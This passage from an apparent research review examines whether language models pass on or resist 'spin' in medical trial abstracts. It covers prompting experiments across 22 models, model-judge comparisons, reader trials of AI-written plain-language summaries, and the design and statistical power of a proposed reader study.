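Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. In the first two, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier classification. In the third, they asked the model to check for spin and rate the treatment in the same answer. The table gives the difference in benefit ratings between the two versions of the cancer abstracts.

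| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
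| BioMedGPT 7B | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Asking the model to look for spin first worked best, but all three versions of the prompt also told it to treat an abstract with spin "with a higher level of skepticism". The improvement could come from looking for spin, from this instruction or from both. A prompt that asked the model to look for spin but didn't mention scepticism would help separate the two effects.

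A small difference isn't always a good sign. A model that gave every treatment a 5 would have a difference of zero, and BioMedGPT's 0.00 may well have a similar cause. AlpaCare's −1.29 is an overcorrection, because the model now rated treatments lower when the abstract had spin. On the colposcopy pair, the best prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin, but also from 3 to 2 for the version without. Evaluators should therefore report the average rating for each version beside the difference.

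None of the 30 trials had a significant primary outcome, so the experiment also can't show whether the prompt makes a model underrate treatments that work. An evaluator should test such a prompt on trials with clear benefits before adopting it.

The prompts worked less well on the 150 other abstracts. Correct labels reduced the difference from 1.99 to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Looking for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. In ordinary use nobody supplies a correct label, so the gain would be modest. Yun and colleagues tested these prompts only on ratings, not on written summaries.

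All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier and were prompted to answer with only a number. Current models can reason at length before they answer, which might help them compare a conclusion with the results. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Ajdovec and colleagues published in 2026, but they used older models and only had them match pairs of outcomes.

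### Models as stand-ins for lay readers

To find out whether summaries pass spin on, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models explain both versions of each cancer abstract in language a fifth-grader could understand. Three models then read the summaries and answered the SPIIN questions. The same three had also rated the original abstracts, which makes this comparison possible:

| Judge | Difference for abstracts | Difference for summaries | Summaries ÷ abstracts |
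|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 | 1.01 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 | 0.98 |

The difference depends much more on the judge than on which model wrote the summary. A study that used only OpenBioLLM as a judge would have reported an effect 75 percent larger than one that used only Claude, from the same summaries. Dividing each judge's result for the summaries by its result for the abstracts removes most of this disagreement. All three ratios are close to 1, so for these judges the summaries preserved the contrast between the two versions almost completely. Yun and colleagues leave open whether models amplify spin, and the ratios show no sign of amplification on average.

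The results varied suspiciously little between summarizers, though, given how much the example summaries in the paper differ. OpenBioLLM's summary of a brain tumour abstract with spin says that the treatment didn't help patients live longer or stay independent longer, then adds that it made the tumours less likely to return. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B's summary of a leukaemia abstract reports similar survival in both groups, then says that the treatment "itself was a good thing for survival". The second summary would probably give a patient a much better opinion of the treatment than the first would, and judges that can't detect such differences are of little use for choosing a summarizer.

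The judges were also models rather than the intended lay readers, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two groups' ratings. The test shows that the contrast between the two versions remains after simplification, but it doesn't measure how much it would change a patient's mind. The 2019 news experiments suggest the effect on patients could be substantial.

### Reader tests of model summaries so far

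Several recent experiments have tested model summaries on readers, but most measured whether readers understood or liked them. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, randomly assigned readers to three published summaries or to three that ChatGPT had helped write. The 453 readers who completed the trial answered 10 comprehension questions, getting 88.9 percent right with the ChatGPT-assisted summaries and 89.0 percent with the others. The interval for the difference, −1.9 to 2.0 points, is well within the 10-point margin the researchers had set.

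This is good evidence that such summaries can be as easy to understand as human ones. But people had checked the ChatGPT summaries and corrected numerical errors before the trial, so the evidence doesn't apply to unedited chatbot summaries. Readers can also understand a summary and misjudge the treatment's benefit. For example, a reader of the breast cancer summary could correctly answer that responses lasted longer with fulvestrant but wrongly believe that it was the better drug.

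Chan and colleagues found that comprehension was higher with personalized summaries by GPT-5.2 than with expert-written ones. However, their 50 readers always read the expert summaries first and asked a chatbot at least three questions before seeing each personalized one. Practice or the extra conversation could explain some of the gain. Readers could also answer the comprehension questions from a plain-language summary alone. To detect omissions, an evaluator should write the questions from the trial's main results before seeing any summary.

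Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which readers understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones but rated the two similarly, so quality ratings are a poor substitute for testing what readers understand. In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker asked editors and lay people to rate 36 summaries without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT's summaries scored 1 point higher out of 10 for information and 2 points higher for readability, but a summary with spin could score equally well on both.

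The best evidence that a slanted model summary changes people's opinions comes from web search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 2,004 people saw mock results pages on four publicly debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, those stressing benefits shifted attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations in favour, and those stressing harms shifted them by 0.27 against. Only the summaries stressing harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

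These effects are about as large as the one in SPIIN, and the results for harms are another reason to test for distortion in the unfavourable direction. But the researchers chose the slant themselves, so the experiment shows that a slanted summary can influence readers but doesn't measure how often models write one. It also had no neutral summary for comparison. No published trial appears to have given people unedited model summaries of abstracts with and without spin and asked them how beneficial the treatment seems.

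### Running the test on model summaries

Such a trial needs three summaries of each study. A model writes one from the published abstract with spin and another from the version without it. A person writes the third, a neutral control. Suppose readers give these average ratings of benefit:

| Summary | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Model summary of the abstract with spin | 5.6 |
| Model summary of the abstract without spin | 4.3 |
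| Neutral human-written summary | 3.9 |

The difference between the first two, 1.3 points, is the effect of the source's spin after the model has summarized it. The next difference, 0.4 points, is how much rosier the model's summary is than the human control when the source has no spin. The total effect on someone who reads a model summary of the published abstract is the sum, 1.7 points. Without the human control, the evaluator would measure only the 1.3 points and miss anything the model adds to every summary.

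The control summary has to make the treatment look neither better nor worse than the full report supports. Its writer should start from the registered primary outcome and the numbers in the full report, and say what the confidence interval does and doesn't rule out. The control should be about as long as the model summaries and contain no general warnings like those the 2019 researchers added. Two coders can then check it with the codebook used for the other summaries, including the items for unfavourable distortion.

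Even a good control doesn't show how readers should rate the treatment, so it helps to have clinicians rate it from the full report. Yavchitz and colleagues did this and found that assessors overestimated the benefit from 10 of 41 news stories. If clinicians rate a treatment 4 from the full report, a summary that leads readers to rate it 2 is as far off as one that leads them to rate it 6.

A summary can mislead by leaving facts out, so the three summaries should be allowed to differ in content. To test whether wording alone has an effect, an evaluator can add a fourth summary that states the same facts as the model's summary in neutral language.

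The benefit question from SPIIN is a good primary outcome because it allows comparison with earlier results. Researchers could also ask readers whether the trial showed that the new treatment was better, showed that it wasn't, or was inconclusive. This would detect the misunderstanding that readers of the neutral Naranex abstract seem to have had.

The number of trials matters as much as the number of readers. Let $J$ be the number of trials and $m$ the number of readers for each version of each trial. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of ratings among readers of the same text, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effect from one trial to another. If each reader rates one summary, the standard error of the average difference between two versions is

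$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Jm}}.$$

Adding readers per text shrinks only the second term. The table uses a $\sigma$ of 2.5 points, which is roughly the value in the news experiments, and a $\tau$ of 1 point, which is a guess.

| Trials | Readers per version of each trial | Readers per group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 0.84 points |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.67 points |
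| 30 | 15 | 450 | 0.48 points |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.47 points |

Spreading the same 150 readers per group over 30 trials instead of 10 gives a more precise result. The second row matches the size of SPIIN, and an effect of 0.71 would only just exceed that row's margin. A study of that size could detect an effect like the one in the news stories, but could not establish that one model's summaries mislead readers half a point more than another's.

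The analysis has to account for several people reading the same text. In the news experiments, Boutron and colleagues used a mixed model in which stories could differ both in their average rating and in the effect of spin. Treating all 300 ratings as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

Each reader should see only one version of a trial's summary, because comparing two would reveal what the evaluator is testing. A reader can rate summaries of several trials if the order is random and the analysis accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. Jankowski and colleagues told their participants that the study was about how the format of results affects comprehension, and did not tell them about spin.

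Readers also shouldn't know who wrote a summary. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. The participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written, but their beliefs about who wrote them affected their ratings. Hiding the author doesn't stop readers from guessing. In Devane and colleagues' trial, readers attributed 55 percent of the human-written summaries to AI. An evaluator can ask readers to guess the author after their last rating and check whether the guesses explain any of the difference in ratings.

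Dropout can bias the result if more people quit when reading one version than another. In the Naranex experiment, 26 percent of those assigned an abstract never finished, but the dropout rate was similar in all four groups. The evaluator should report the dropout rate for each kind of summary.

A trial with several hundred readers is too expensive to repeat for every new prompt or model. Model judges can do the routine screening if they have first rated the same summaries as the human readers. The evaluator should check whether a judge ranks the summarizers as people do, and whether the same summaries shift its ratings and theirs. If both are true, a large change in the judge's ratings is a good reason to recruit readers again.
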